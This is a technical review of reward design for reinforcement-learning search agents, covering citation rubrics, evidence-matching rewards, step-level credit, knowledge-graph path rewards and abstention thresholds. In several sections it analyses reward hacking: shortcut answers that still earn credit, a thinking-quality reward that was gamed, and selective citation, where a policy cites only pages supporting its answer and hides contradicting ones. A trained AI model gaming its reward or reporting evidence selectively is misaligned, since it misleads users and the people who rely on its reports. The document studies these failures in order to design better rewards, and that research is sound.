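After each rollout, a judge reads the final response and records the name it gives for each placeholder. A statement remains eligible only if the response names all its entities, so statements 3 and 4 are ruled out if the response never names the architect. The names don't have to match the ones in the graph that produced the question, so a response can take a different valid route.

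A program then collects the text that the policy retrieved during the rollout from the pages it cites, and the judge checks whether this text fully supports each remaining statement. A page that the policy cites but never retrieved contributes no text.

Finally, the program starts from E0, moves between supported statements that share an entity, and drops any statement it can't reach. Suppose the pages support every statement except the fourth. The first three then concern a hall and an architect with no link to the mayor, so only one of the five statements counts. Without this step, a policy could earn credit by finding any copper-roofed hall, even one unrelated to the answer.

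The rubric score is the share of statements that survive. Write R₀ for the outcome reward, which is 1 or 0, and R̂ for the rubric score divided by the highest rubric score in the group. The final reward is

$$R = (1-\alpha)R_0 + \alpha R_0\hat{R}$$

The experiments mostly used α = 0.3. Here are three possible rollouts for the mayor question, whose reference answer is Baker:

| Rollout | Answer | Statements that count | R̂ | Reward |
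|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents everything except the copper roof | Baker | 4 of 5 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Names only the town and its mayor | Baker | 1 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.775 |
| Names the hall, architect and town, but trusts the local history | Adams | 3 of 5 | 0.75 | 0 |

The first rollout gets the full reward despite the gap because the program compares it with the best in the group. The third gets nothing because the formula multiplies the rubric score by R₀. This method, called *answer gating*, gives a process reward only when the final answer is correct.

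If these three rollouts formed one group, their advantages would be +0.95, +0.43 and −1.38, so the update would still make the shortcut in the second row more likely. In a group of eight with at least two wrong answers, the mean reward is at most 0.75, so a shortcut that earns 0.775 has a positive advantage. The rubric discourages shortcuts mainly on questions that the policy already answers well. For example, if four rollouts earn 1.0 and four earn 0.775, the advantages are +1 and −1, whereas an outcome reward would give all eight an advantage of zero.

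CaRR counts at most 20 cited pages, to stop the policy from citing everything it finds. Below that limit, irrelevant citations don't reduce the reward. The judge reads the cited text as one pool, so it doesn't check that each citation appears next to the sentence it supports.

### What the citation reward changed

*Chaining the Evidence* trained policies of 4 and 30 billion parameters on the DeepDive questions, after both had learned to imitate 832 rollouts from a larger model. The table compares CaRR with plain GRPO and with E-GRPO, which gives a wrong answer partial credit based on the share of stored intermediate entities that the policy found. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and xbench-DeepSearch is another search test. GAIA tests general assistants, and the version used here leaves out questions about images and other files. The figures are the percentages of questions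 answered correctly with a limit of 128,000 tokens per question, twice the training limit.

| Policy and reward | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| 4B, GRPO | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 4B, E-GRPO | 14.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| 4B, CaRR | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 30B before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
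| 30B, GRPO | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 30B, E-GRPO | 18.5 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| 30B, CaRR | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

CaRR scored highest in every column at both policy sizes. With the 30-billion-parameter policy, it led GRPO by an average of 6.0 points here but 2.6 points at the training limit of 64,000 tokens, so much of its benefit appeared when the policy had room for a longer search. After GRPO training, the larger policy did slightly worse on BrowseComp than before reinforcement learning. The number of tool calls kept falling during training with GRPO, but fell and then rose with CaRR.

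One training question illustrates the shortcut. Its clues lead through a charity, a hospital and a city to a scenic road in Ontario, and the task is to name who took over the road in the early 1970s. The GRPO policy identified the road from the end of the question and correctly answered the St. Lawrence Parks Commission, but guessed that the city was Ottawa or St. Paul. The CaRR policy identified the city as Kingston and cited pages for the earlier steps as well, but it took 41 rounds, compared with 21 for the GRPO policy.

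Even so, about half of the statements behind the CaRR policy's correct answers failed at least one check. The comparison covers BrowseComp questions that all three 30-billion-parameter policies answered correctly, with an average of 10.1 statements each. On average, 5.2 statements passed every check for the CaRR policy, compared with 4.5 for the policy before reinforcement learning and 4.0 for the GRPO policy. The ranking is unsurprising because CaRR trains on this measure.

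The ablations most clearly support answer gating, which gives rubric credit only to correct answers. Averaged over the four tests, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 36.6 with the full method, 31.9 without the connection check, and 27.1 without answer gating, which is below plain GRPO's 28.7. Early in training, many groups contain no correct answer. If seven rollouts in such a group run out of tokens and the eighth wrongly answers "Adams" with good citations, ungated credit gives the eighth an advantage of +2.65.

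The choice of α also affected the average, which was 30.8 at α = 0.1 and 32.4 at α = 0.5. Since these runs used the same four tests as the main results, choosing α = 0.3 may make the method look somewhat better than it is.

People checked the judge on ten rollouts and agreed with it on 97.7% of 128 entities and 95.1% of 164 statements. Those rollouts came from the policy before reinforcement learning, so the check can't show whether the trained policy had learned to write what the judge accepts.

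### Comparing citations with a stored list

A dataset that marks the correct evidence allows a check without a judge. He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, trained 3-billion-parameter policies to verify claims. The policy gets a claim, searches up to three times, and returns a label (supported, refuted or not enough information) with the identifiers of its evidence. If P is the set of items that the policy cites and G the set that annotators marked, the evidence reward is

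$$R_{\text{evidence}} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

Each irrelevant citation enlarges the denominator, which lowers the reward however long the list is. A correct label earns 2 points, but for supported and refuted claims the policy gets both points only if it cites every marked item. It gets 1 point if it cites more than half of them, and none otherwise. A correctly formatted response earns 1 more point.

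For a supported claim with four marked items, the reward works out as follows:

| Response | Label | Evidence | Format | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, all four items | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Right label, three items and one irrelevant item | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
| Wrong label, all four items | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Right label, one item | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |

Here credit for the answer depends on the evidence, the reverse of CaRR. A wrong label with complete evidence earns more than a right label with thin evidence. This sensibly discourages guessing when there are only three labels, but it relies heavily on the list of passages marked as evidence. A policy that finds a different passage proving the same claim loses both evidence credit and label credit.

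Without the evidence reward, the Qwen policy's evidence score rose for 40 steps and then declined. Without the condition on the label, the share of responses that cited all the marked evidence fell sharply after 60 steps and recovered only partly.

The full reward raised the share of FEVER claims with both the label and the evidence correct from 19.0% to 49.1%. Nearly all of that gain came from supported and refuted claims. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the share rose from 22.8% to 38.8%, but more than half of that gain came from claims labelled "not enough information", for which the evaluation did not require all the marked evidence. The policy still got both the label and the evidence right for only 11.4% of supported SciFact claims and 14.8% of contradicted ones.

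### Giving each search its own credit

CaRR and Veri-R1 still give each rollout a single score, so a useless query in a good rollout gets credit too. Step-level methods give different searches within a rollout different advantages. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes and compares three of these methods.

*Information gain* is the basis of IGPO. After each search, the program computes the probability that the policy would produce the reference answer g, given everything in the rollout so far. The step reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

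$$r_t = \log \pi(g \mid \text{rollout to step } t) - \log \pi(g \mid \text{rollout to step } t-1)$$

Suppose the probability of "Thomas Baker" is 0.02 at the start, 0.10 after the policy finds the architect, 0.08 after a distracting page, and 0.80 after it finds the council minutes. The three searches receive rewards of 1.61, −0.22 and 2.30. IGPO normalises these rewards separately from the outcome reward, and each step's advantage also includes discounted rewards from later steps.

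This reward needs neither a judge nor a list of documents. It can separate good searches from bad ones even when every final answer in the group is wrong, a case in which GRPO learns nothing. But it also rewards searches that led to wrong answers. *CIGPO* (2026), which uses a related reward, measured an average total gain of 4.06 for rollouts with correct answers, 2.10 for wrong answers in a valid format, and 2.97 for rollouts that broke the format. Easier questions may account for some of the difference. Errors in the reference answer also distort the reward. If the reference answer names Adams, finding the minutes could earn a negative reward. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same quantity to decide which unfinished rollouts to continue.

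GiGPO compares actions that different rollouts took from similar states. If three rollouts have retrieved the fact that Ellen Marsh designed the hall, the program can group their next queries and compare how well each rollout ended. This comparison gives each query a step advantage, which GiGPO adds to the usual one. It discounts the outcome by each step's distance from the end, which favours short rollouts. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a search one step before a correct answer gets a reward of 0.9, and a search three steps before it gets 0.73.

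To create this comparison, Tree-GRPO returns to an intermediate point in a rollout and generates new branches from there. If one branch reaches Baker and another reaches Adams, their shared beginning can't explain the difference, though it may still be due to chance. The advantage is the sum of a comparison within the tree and one across all the trees for the question.

*Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Wang, Xi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a fourth method, CW-GRPO, which uses a judge's verdicts to divide the outcome advantage among searches. The judge checks whether each search found new, relevant evidence and whether the reasoning was sound. In a successful rollout, only searches that pass both tests receive credit. If a rollout has an advantage of +1 and two of its four searches pass, those two get +2 each and the others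 get 0. In a failed rollout, every search gets the same advantage, because a sensible query can fail when the corpus lacks the answer.

On 400 hard questions, CW-GRPO scored 31.4% with an 8-billion-parameter policy, compared with 29.9% for GRPO. The difference is about six questions, and the table doesn't show how much scores varied across training runs. Removing either of the judge's two tests lowered the score to 29.2% or 28.6%, below plain GRPO. Wang, Xi and colleagues conclude that the method needs both tests, but noise could produce similar results.

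### Step credit against a plain outcome reward

Each of these methods did well in its own paper, but the papers used different corpora, data and settings. In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues reimplemented GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO in one codebase, along with Search-R1's exact-match reward. They used 9,000 training questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 4,125 test questions from five datasets. They also added missing documents to the 2018 Wikipedia corpus, which affected accuracy more than the choice of method did.

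The table gives average exact match in percent. "Native" means the tool-call format the model had already learned, and "tags" means Search-R1's simpler search markers.

| Model and format | Outcome reward | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, native | **49.5** | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, native | **45.2** | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tags | 42.4 | **45.4** | 42.9 | 44.9 |
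| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | **41.3** |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, tags | **45.5** | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

Zhao and colleagues report that the plain outcome reward scored highest in three of the five settings, third in another and last in the remaining one. Averaged over all five, it and GiGPO both scored 44.4, compared with 42.6 for Tree-GRPO and 38.7 for IGPO. IGPO depends on the policy's own probabilities, which Zhao and colleagues suggest were too unreliable in the base model to guide the search.

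The rankings can change with the training setup. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with tags, doubling the number of questions per training step from 32 to 64 raised the outcome reward's score from 39.6 to 44.9 and moved it from third place to first, while Tree-GRPO fell from first to last. A small win in a single configuration therefore deserves little weight for any of these methods, including the outcome reward.

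Zhao and colleagues then tested whether training had improved the searches themselves. They ran the four Qwen3-8B policies on 2,000 unused questions with marked documents. At every step, they also had the untrained model write the next query from the same history. *Recall* below is the share of marked documents that the queries retrieved, and *overlap* is the share of results that earlier searches had already returned.

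| Training method | Searches per question | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Overlap, trained | Overlap, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 2.00 | 37.2% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 49.6% | 40.0% | 10.5% | 7.6% |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.1% | 43.6% | 40.2% | 36.0% |
| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 39.8% | 42.6% | 26.5% | 8.7% |

Only GiGPO improved recall, and it searched least. IGPO searched most and often retrieved the same documents again. Zhao and colleagues call this over-correction, meaning that a strong step reward improves one part of the search at the expense of another. They attribute GiGPO's short searches to its discount and IGPO's long searches to its reward at every step.

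The explanation for GiGPO fits its other runs, which averaged about 1.6 searches in all five settings. The explanation for IGPO has weaker support. With 64 questions per training step instead of 32, the same model trained with IGPO made only 1.47 searches per question, fewer than the 2.05 under the outcome reward. Much of IGPO's overlap also comes from the length of its histories, since the untrained model repeated itself almost as often when it continued from them. The extra searches didn't reduce accuracy on these 2,000 questions, where IGPO scored highest, at 66.1%.

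A designer could reasonably start with an outcome reward and add step credit only if it helps across several settings and seeds. The comparison didn't include CaRR or CW-GRPO, whose process credit depends on a correct final answer, so it isn't evidence against them.

### What a citation leaves open

A citation check compares a statement only with the cited page, so a policy can pass by accurately citing a page that is wrong, as the local history is about Adams. In the CaRR example, "Adams" earned no reward only because it did not match the reference answer. A wrong intermediate statement can still pass, because the judge has no reference answer for it and accepts any entity that the cited pages support.

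A policy can also cite a page without having relied on it. It can recall that Baker was mayor and then search for a page to cite. Its response would be identical to one from a policy that learned the fact from the minutes. A designer could try to tell the two apart by rerunning the rollout with the cited passage removed or altered and seeing whether the answer changes. This test can mislead when another page states the same fact.

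A harder problem is *selective citation*, in which the policy cites pages that support its answer and omits those that contradict it. CaRR judges support using only the cited pages. If a rollout reads the minutes and the local history, answers "Adams" and cites only the history, the judge never sees that the minutes contradict the answer. Citing the minutes as well could only lower the rubric score. Answer gating limits the damage when a correct reference answer exists, but it doesn't help with open-ended reports.

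Searching more widely makes it easier to find a page that supports an error. Suppose each page independently has a 10% chance of containing a particular error. A policy that reads one page has a 10% chance of finding support for the error, but one that reads 20 pages has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88% chance. Several agreeing citations may add little evidence if the text was copied from one page to another.

None of these studies measured how often selective citation happens, but *Chaining the Evidence* contains a small example of a related behaviour. One BrowseComp question describes a spy who accidentally revealed himself in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The CaRR policy found a page about a spy whose cover failed in Shanghai. Its reasoning included the detail that an old acquaintance had recognised him there, followed by "but we can cite that". The final answer was correct, and the paper presents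 the case as one of rigorous verification. However, the response mentions the acquaintance and cites the page without pointing out that this detail doesn't match the question's group of foreign officers.

Giving the judge every page that the rollout retrieved would expose contradictions that the policy read and omitted, but the judge would have much more text to read. The policy could still avoid reading contradictions by putting its answer in the query, for example by searching for "Mayor Adams Northwick 1987" instead of "Northwick mayor 1987". To catch this, the verifier would have to run its own neutral search.

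## Computing rewards from knowledge-graph paths

A multi-hop question generated from a knowledge graph comes with both the final answer and a *path*, the chain of triples that leads to it. For the mayor question, the path runs from Mercer Hall to Ellen Marsh to Northwick to Thomas Baker. A verifier can compare the policy's written reasoning, or *trace*, with this path to compute a process reward without a judge, web pages or human labels for the steps. But the path records only one way to reach the answer, and the simplest comparison checks only which entities the trace mentions.

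### A reward for naming the path

Kansal and Jha (January 2026) add a reward for covering the path to a reward for the answer. Let T(r) be the set of words in the trace and T(P) the set that represents the path's entities. Coverage is the share of the path's set that appears in the trace:

$$c = \frac{|T(r) \cap T(P)|}{|T(P)|}$$

The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \phi\,\min\big(1.2\,c + 0.3\,[\text{at least two hits}],\ 1.5\big)$$

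The answer term is +0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The bracket equals 1 if the trace mentions at least two of the path's entities, and the factor φ shrinks the path reward when the trace repeats itself.

Suppose the mayor question is multiple choice, like their medical questions, so the policy only has to pick a letter. The path has four entities, and φ is 1 because none of these traces is repetitive. The last column shows the reward with answer gating, which the original formula lacks.

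| Trace | Coverage | Path reward | Total as printed | Total with answer gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names all four entities, picks Baker | 4/4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Names only Northwick and Baker, picks Baker | 2/4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Names no entity, picks Baker | 0/4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Names all four entities, picks Adams | 4/4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Names all except Baker, picks Adams | 3/4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1 |

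Both wrong answers score higher than the right answer that names no entity. Nothing else in the paper changes this. Its summary of the algorithm has no gate, and the repetition penalty would have to cut the path reward by more than a quarter to bring the fourth trace below 0.1. Kansal and Jha give the same formula on their project page, also without a gate.

A wrong answer can outscore a right one only if its path reward is more than 1.1 higher. In this example, that requires the right answer's trace to include at most one of the four entities. This should be rare, because the question and the options usually mention some of these entities.

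A more common problem arises because Kansal and Jha used only two rollouts per question. In a group of two, GRPO gives the rollout with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference. If both answers are wrong, the trace that names one more entity gets the full +1. If both are right, the path reward also decides the update. With a policy that is right 71% of the time, about the accuracy of their smaller model before reinforcement learning, both rollouts get the same answer reward in at least 59% of groups.

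### Mentioning a relation and asserting it

Here are two possible traces for the mayor question:

- "Ellen Marsh designed Mercer Hall. She was born in Northwick, where Thomas Baker was mayor."
- "Ellen Marsh did not design Mercer Hall. She was not born in Northwick, where Thomas Baker was never mayor."

Both traces contain all four entities, so each earns the maximum path reward of 1.5. The formula ignores negation and the relation, so a trace that swapped the architect and the mayor would score the same. If the program counts single words instead of whole names, "Mercer" and "Hall" could satisfy the two-hit condition by themselves.

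The formula compares sets of words, and the project page says "we just compare tokens". The algorithm summary, however, describes a stricter check, in which a program extracts triples from the trace and verifies them against the path. That check would catch the denials if the extraction were accurate.

Coverage is easier to raise on multiple-choice questions, because the question often names the first entity on the path and the correct option often names the last. A trace that discusses every option can therefore mention both entities, whichever answer the model picks. Reviewing every option is sensible, but the reward doesn't depend on how well the model does it.

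### What the path reward added in medicine

Kansal and Jha first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions, on 19,660 of their medical questions. They kept the other 5,000 for reinforcement learning. They tested the model on ICD-Bench, which has 3,675 questions made from paths of two to five triples.

They compared several rewards on an 8-billion-parameter model:

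| Reward used after fine-tuning | ICD-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 70.86% |
| Path only | 79.29% |
| Answer only, +1 or 0 | 79.46% |
| Answer only, +0.1 or −1 | 79.54% |
| Path and answer, +1 or 0 | 68.03% |
| Path and answer, +0.1 or −1 | 82.20% |
| Path, answer, similarity and thinking quality | 55.21% |

The similarity reward measured word overlap with a trace written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The thinking-quality reward gave half its credit to any trace longer than 20 characters and the rest for numbered lists and words such as "first" and "therefore". A policy can satisfy those rules without reasoning any better, and Kansal and Jha report that the thinking-quality reward led to reward hacking.

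Most of the improvement came from rewarding the answer alone, which raised accuracy by 8.7 points. Adding a reward for the path raised it by another 2.7 points.

Even the 2.7 points are uncertain, because the two rewards that combine the path and the answer should have trained the policy almost identically. A right answer earns 1 more than a wrong one in one version and 1.1 more in the other. With two rollouts per group, this changes an advantage only when their path rewards differ by between 1 and 1.1. Yet the accuracies were 14 points apart. Either the results vary a lot from run to run, or the program weighted the terms differently from the printed formula. The table gives one figure per reward, so the variation between runs is unknown.

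Kansal and Jha also tried reinforcement learning without fine-tuning, using 5,000, 10,000 and 24,660 questions. Adding a path reward to the answer reward lowered accuracy each time, by 1.8 to 3.3 points. All of these runs scored below fine-tuning alone.

The main experiment used a 14-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning on all 24,660 questions gave an accuracy of 75.95%, while fine-tuning on most of them and using the rest for reinforcement learning gave 83.62%. The gain was 7.5 points on questions from four-triple paths and 11.1 points on those from five-triple paths, although no training path had more than three triples. Kansal and Jha credit this to the path reward, but they report no 14-billion-parameter run with the answer reward alone, and that reward produced most of the gain on the smaller model.

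### What a gain on generated questions means

ICD-Bench and the training questions came from the same medical graph and generation method. The paper's main text describes a strict separation of paths and entities between the two sets, but according to an appendix, individual entities and triples could appear in both. Only 1.0% of test questions shared a chain of three triples with a training question. Accuracy on these was 78.4%, compared with 82.0% on questions that shared no triples, so memorised chains do not explain the result.

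The gain therefore shows that the policy got better at new questions made the same way as its training questions, including ones from longer paths, but not that it would do better on questions that clinicians wrote. If the graph contains a false triple, the policy can learn it during training and get credit for it on the test.

A longer path also doesn't guarantee harder reasoning. The trained policy's accuracy was highest, at 89.33%, on questions from five-triple paths. One of these questions describes a 17-year-old with a bone cancer who has trouble eating enough during chemotherapy, and the right option concerns the risk of anabolic steroids in pregnancy. The path passes through brain neoplasms and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but neither appears in the policy's trace. The policy reaches the right option using learned facts about steroids, so the question did not need the whole path. The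 trace also includes the false statement that the patient is "not yet of childbearing age", an error that path coverage cannot detect.

The same caution applies to the comparisons with other models. Kansal and Jha's model scored higher on the long-path questions than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two general models from late 2025, but neither was trained on questions from this generator. QwQ-Med-3, a 32-billion-parameter medical model trained on similar data, is a fairer comparison. With each model taking a majority vote over 16 answers, Kansal and Jha's model scored 59.05% on the hardest questions and QwQ-Med-3 scored 49.69%. On the easiest questions, QwQ-Med-3 scored higher, with 96.75% against 94.23%.

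Kansal and Jha also shuffled the incorrect answer options and found that accuracy fell by only about one point. The correct option stayed in place, so the shuffle doesn't test whether the policy preferred certain letters.

### Adding a gate

*Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026) uses a similar path reward but sets it to zero whenever the answer is wrong. The last column of the mayor table shows the original formula with this change. Every wrong answer gets −1, so it can never outscore a right one, and comparing two wrong answers provides no signal.

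A larger penalty for wrong answers would also keep their rewards below those of right answers. But two wrong answers would get the same penalty, so the path reward would still determine which one the update reinforces.

K2V, the method that turns hidden graph entities into fill-in-the-blank questions, provides the best test of this point. Yuan and colleagues use the graph for the question and the answer, but a judge checks the reasoning. They started from general marking criteria based on scoring guides for Advanced Placement courses, which are college-level courses for American high-school students. A language model adapts these criteria to each question and its answer, and the judge marks every item on the resulting checklist as met or not met. If p is the share of items met, then

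$$R = R_{\text{format}} + 6\,[\text{right answer}] + p\,[\text{right answer}]$$

The format reward is at most 0.75. With perfect formatting, a wrong answer earns 0.75 and a right one earns between 6.75 and 7.75, depending on the reasoning.

Removing the gate on p badly damaged training, even though a wrong answer could then receive a reward of at most 1.75, far below that of any well-formatted right answer. The table shows accuracy in percent for a 3-billion-parameter policy on SeedBench (agriculture), LawBench (law) and MedQA (medicine).

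| Reward | SeedBench | LawBench | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and gated checklist | 62.82 | 43.27 | 78.45 |
| Answer only | 61.58 | 37.97 | 75.86 |
| Answer and ungated checklist | 53.35 | 35.10 | 72.18 |
| Checklist only | 43.49 | 36.88 | 66.93 |

Without the gate, the policy scored high on the checklist while its answer reward stayed low, and its responses grew rapidly. With the checklist alone, responses grew until the program ran out of memory at around step 500. Longer responses probably met more checklist items because they included more material.

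A bonus of at most 1 could do so much harm next to an answer reward of 6 because it alone determines the advantages in groups with no right answer. The same is true of ungated citation credit in CaRR. Because rewards are normalised within groups, the size of the answer reward should also matter little. Yuan and colleagues tried answer rewards from 2 to 10, and accuracy on MedQA stayed between 76.3% and 78.8%.

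K2V is tested on three existing benchmarks rather than on questions from its own graph, so its results are better evidence of useful learning than results on ICD-Bench. They support the gate more clearly than they support the checklist, which added 1.2 points on SeedBench and 5.3 on LawBench. Unlike a word count, a judge with a checklist can tell a denial from an assertion. It can also accept reasoning that follows a different route, unless an item requires a particular step. However, the judge has to assess every item, and judges make errors.

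With a gate, an error in the answer key also does more harm. If the key wrongly lists "Adams", a sound trace that ends at Baker receives neither the answer reward nor the reasoning reward.

### Rewarding any valid connection

Some questions, such as "How are Meghan Markle and Queen Elizabeth II associated?", ask for the path itself and may have dozens of correct answers. *UniRel* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the properties of an answer instead of comparing it with a reference path. The policy returns a set of triples, and a rule rewards it for following the format and connecting the named entities. The rule deducts a little for each entity with many links and each common relation, because sharing only a gender, for example, barely connects two people.

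For a question about two entities, a malformed reply earns −3 and a reply that doesn't connect them earns −1. If it does connect them,

$$R = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{E}{7} + \frac{L}{6}\right)$$

where E and L are the sums of the deductions for entities and relations, each between −1 and 0. Suppose two poets are both men and Dante influenced both. The deductions are −0.4 for each poet, −1.0 for "male", −0.6 for Dante, −0.9 for the relation "gender" and −0.4 for "influenced by". Connecting the poets through gender gives E = −1.8 and L = −0.9, for a reward of 0.80. Connecting them through Dante gives E = −1.4 and L = −0.4, for a reward of 0.87.

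The verifier must also confirm that every triple is in the graph, since a policy could otherwise connect any two entities by inventing a triple. Even then, this reward can favour a connection that exists only because of an error in the graph, since a misspelled name or a wrongly extracted relation is likely to be rare.

Tang and colleagues trained policies on 2,000 questions from each of seven graphs. On FB15k-237, a subset of Freebase, a 14-billion-parameter policy connected the two entities in 83.6% of test questions, compared with 17.8% before training. Its connections had an F1 score of only 3.9 out of 100 for overlap with the reference connections. A reward for matching one reference path would therefore have given little credit to most of the replies that connected the entities. The connectivity score doesn't show that the connections were good explanations, because it tests nearly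 the same thing as the training reward.

### Valid reasoning that the path omits

A question with a single answer can also have several valid paths to it. Suppose the graph has Ellen Marsh's birthplace, but a policy learns from a biography of her brother that she came from Northwick. It correctly picks Baker, and its trace names Northwick and Baker but neither the hall nor Marsh. This rollout earns 1.0 under Kansal and Jha's formula. If the other rollout follows the reference path and earns 1.6, the update makes the valid path through the biography less likely. An answer gate doesn't help, because both answers are right.

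If the alternative route is also in the graph, the verifier could find every path from the starting entity to the answer and reward the best match. But some paths reach the right answer through facts that don't answer the question. If Thomas Baker opened Mercer Hall, the triple (Mercer Hall, opened by, Thomas Baker) leads to him but doesn't show who was mayor of the architect's birthplace. In *Reward on Path*, Gao, Lei and colleagues (2026) identify such paths as a source of noise in methods that treat every path to the answer as correct. They train a small model to score how well a path fits the question, then use those scores to train the policy that generates paths. On several datasets, this improved F1 by at least 2.6% over methods that rely on the answer alone.

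*Explore-on-Graph* (2026) instead searches for paths between the question's entities and the answer, then uses a language model to select those that match the question's meaning. This removes coincidental paths before training, so a person can inspect the ones that remain. During training, the policy earns a reward based on the share of the selected paths' steps that it states.

Neither method can recognise a step that is missing from the graph. This could be a large problem for graphs extracted from text. If extraction captures 72.5% of relations, as estimated for K2V, and omissions are independent, a graph would contain all three triples of an alternative route only about 38% of the time (0.725³).

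A language-model judge can fill some of these gaps. *RANGER* (2026) trains a policy to move through a graph and uses a judge to rate whether the information it gathered fully supports the target statements, is relevant but doesn't directly support them, or is far off. The judge can accept a paraphrase or an inference that matches no edge in the graph. In the paper's experiments, even a small judge matched or exceeded a rule-based graph reward. However, a judge that can draw on knowledge from outside the graph can also accept a plausible but false step that the graph can't be used to check.

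### Training with missing or wrong triples

Deleting or corrupting triples in the reference paths during training, with everything else unchanged, would directly measure how much these rewards depend on the graph, but the closest published experiments measure other things.

*Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) reports results on complete and incomplete graphs. Its policy can search both a graph and the web, and receives a separate reward for each type of search. The graph reward depends only on whether the retrieved facts contain the answer. The experiment therefore tests how well a policy performs when the graph lacks facts, not what it learns from a faulty reference path.

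In *Repair Before Reinforce*, Fonseka and Jha (2026) used graphs of about 6,000 triples each on diabetes and gastroparesis, a disorder in which the stomach empties slowly. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model and tested it on a question for every triple. A language model then reviewed the failures, separating facts the fine-tuned model had not learned from unreliable triples. Fonseka and Jha trained the fine-tuned model further on the unlearned facts and removed or set aside the unreliable triples. Reinforcement learning then produced larger and more stable gains than it did without these repairs.

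This fits the idea that bad triples harm training, but the extra training on missed facts could explain the whole difference. The repaired models also reached 100% accuracy on the remaining single-triple questions, but this is less impressive because the repair had removed some of the questions they failed.

A cleaner experiment would keep the questions and answers fixed and replace one entity in, say, 10% or 30% of the reference triples used by the reward. Another run would give every question the path of an unrelated question. If accuracy improved as much in that run as it did with the correct paths, the gain could not have come from the facts in the graph. Each version would need several runs, given the unexplained 14-point difference in the medical experiments.

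### Rewarding the model that builds the graph

All these rewards take the graph as given, but *AutoGraph-R1* (Tsang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to build one. The policy reads documents and writes triples, and the reward measures how useful the resulting graph is for answering a question. When the graph supplies facts directly, the reward is 1 if a judge can deduce the reference answer from the triples retrieved for the question, and 0 otherwise. When the graph serves as an index for finding text, the reward is the share of passages marked as relevant that it helps to retrieve.

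With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a system that retrieves single triples, the average F1 of the final answers rose from 37.96 to 39.38 over five datasets. Using F1 as the reward lowered the average to 35.71. Tsang and colleagues attribute this drop to noise in F1, which can change with small differences in the answer's wording even when the graph is equally good.

Usefulness and accuracy can conflict. If the reference answer is "Adams", the policy earns a reward for extracting the local history's claim about him and none for extracting Baker from the minutes. The policy receives only the documents, which makes it harder to invent triples to suit a particular question. A separate model compared the triples with the source text. For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the F1 score for triple quality on 2WikiMultiHopQA rose from 81.0 to 95.8, so training for usefulness did not make the graph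 less faithful to its documents. The score does not measure whether the documents were right, and a graph trained to yield the stored answers would be a poor tool for checking those answers.

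## Deciding what "I don't know" should earn

The rewards described so far are mainly for giving answers. Some questions have no answer that the policy knows or can find, so the designer also has to decide how to reward an honest "I don't know" relative to a wrong answer. The designer makes this choice deliberately, whereas some runs with token F1 produced missing answers by accident.

### When answering pays

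Suppose a right answer earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the policy's best answer has probability q of being right. Answering earns q on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better however small q is. If two of eight rollouts are right, three are wrong and three abstain, the right ones each get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six each get −0.58, so the update discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer.

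Charging c for a wrong answer separates the two. Answering is now better than abstaining if

$$q - c(1-q) > 0, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.75 for c = 3 and 0.9 for c = 9. If abstaining earns a reward of a instead of 0, the threshold becomes (a + c)/(1 + c). With c = 1, a reward of 0.5 for abstaining raises the threshold to 0.75, and a penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 0.25.

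### How verifier errors move the threshold

The policy's reward depends on whether the verifier accepts an answer, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is right. Suppose the verifier rejects a share n of right answers, accepts a share f of wrong ones, and always recognises an abstention. It accepts the policy's answer with probability q(1 − n) + (1 − q)f, which equals f + Jq, where J = 1 − n − f. If t is the intended threshold c/(1 + c), and J is positive, answering pays when

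$$q > \frac{t - f}{J}$$

| Verifier errors | Threshold at c = 1 | Threshold at c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Rejects 20% of right answers | 0.625 | 0.94 |
| Accepts 10% of wrong answers | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.57 | 0.93 |

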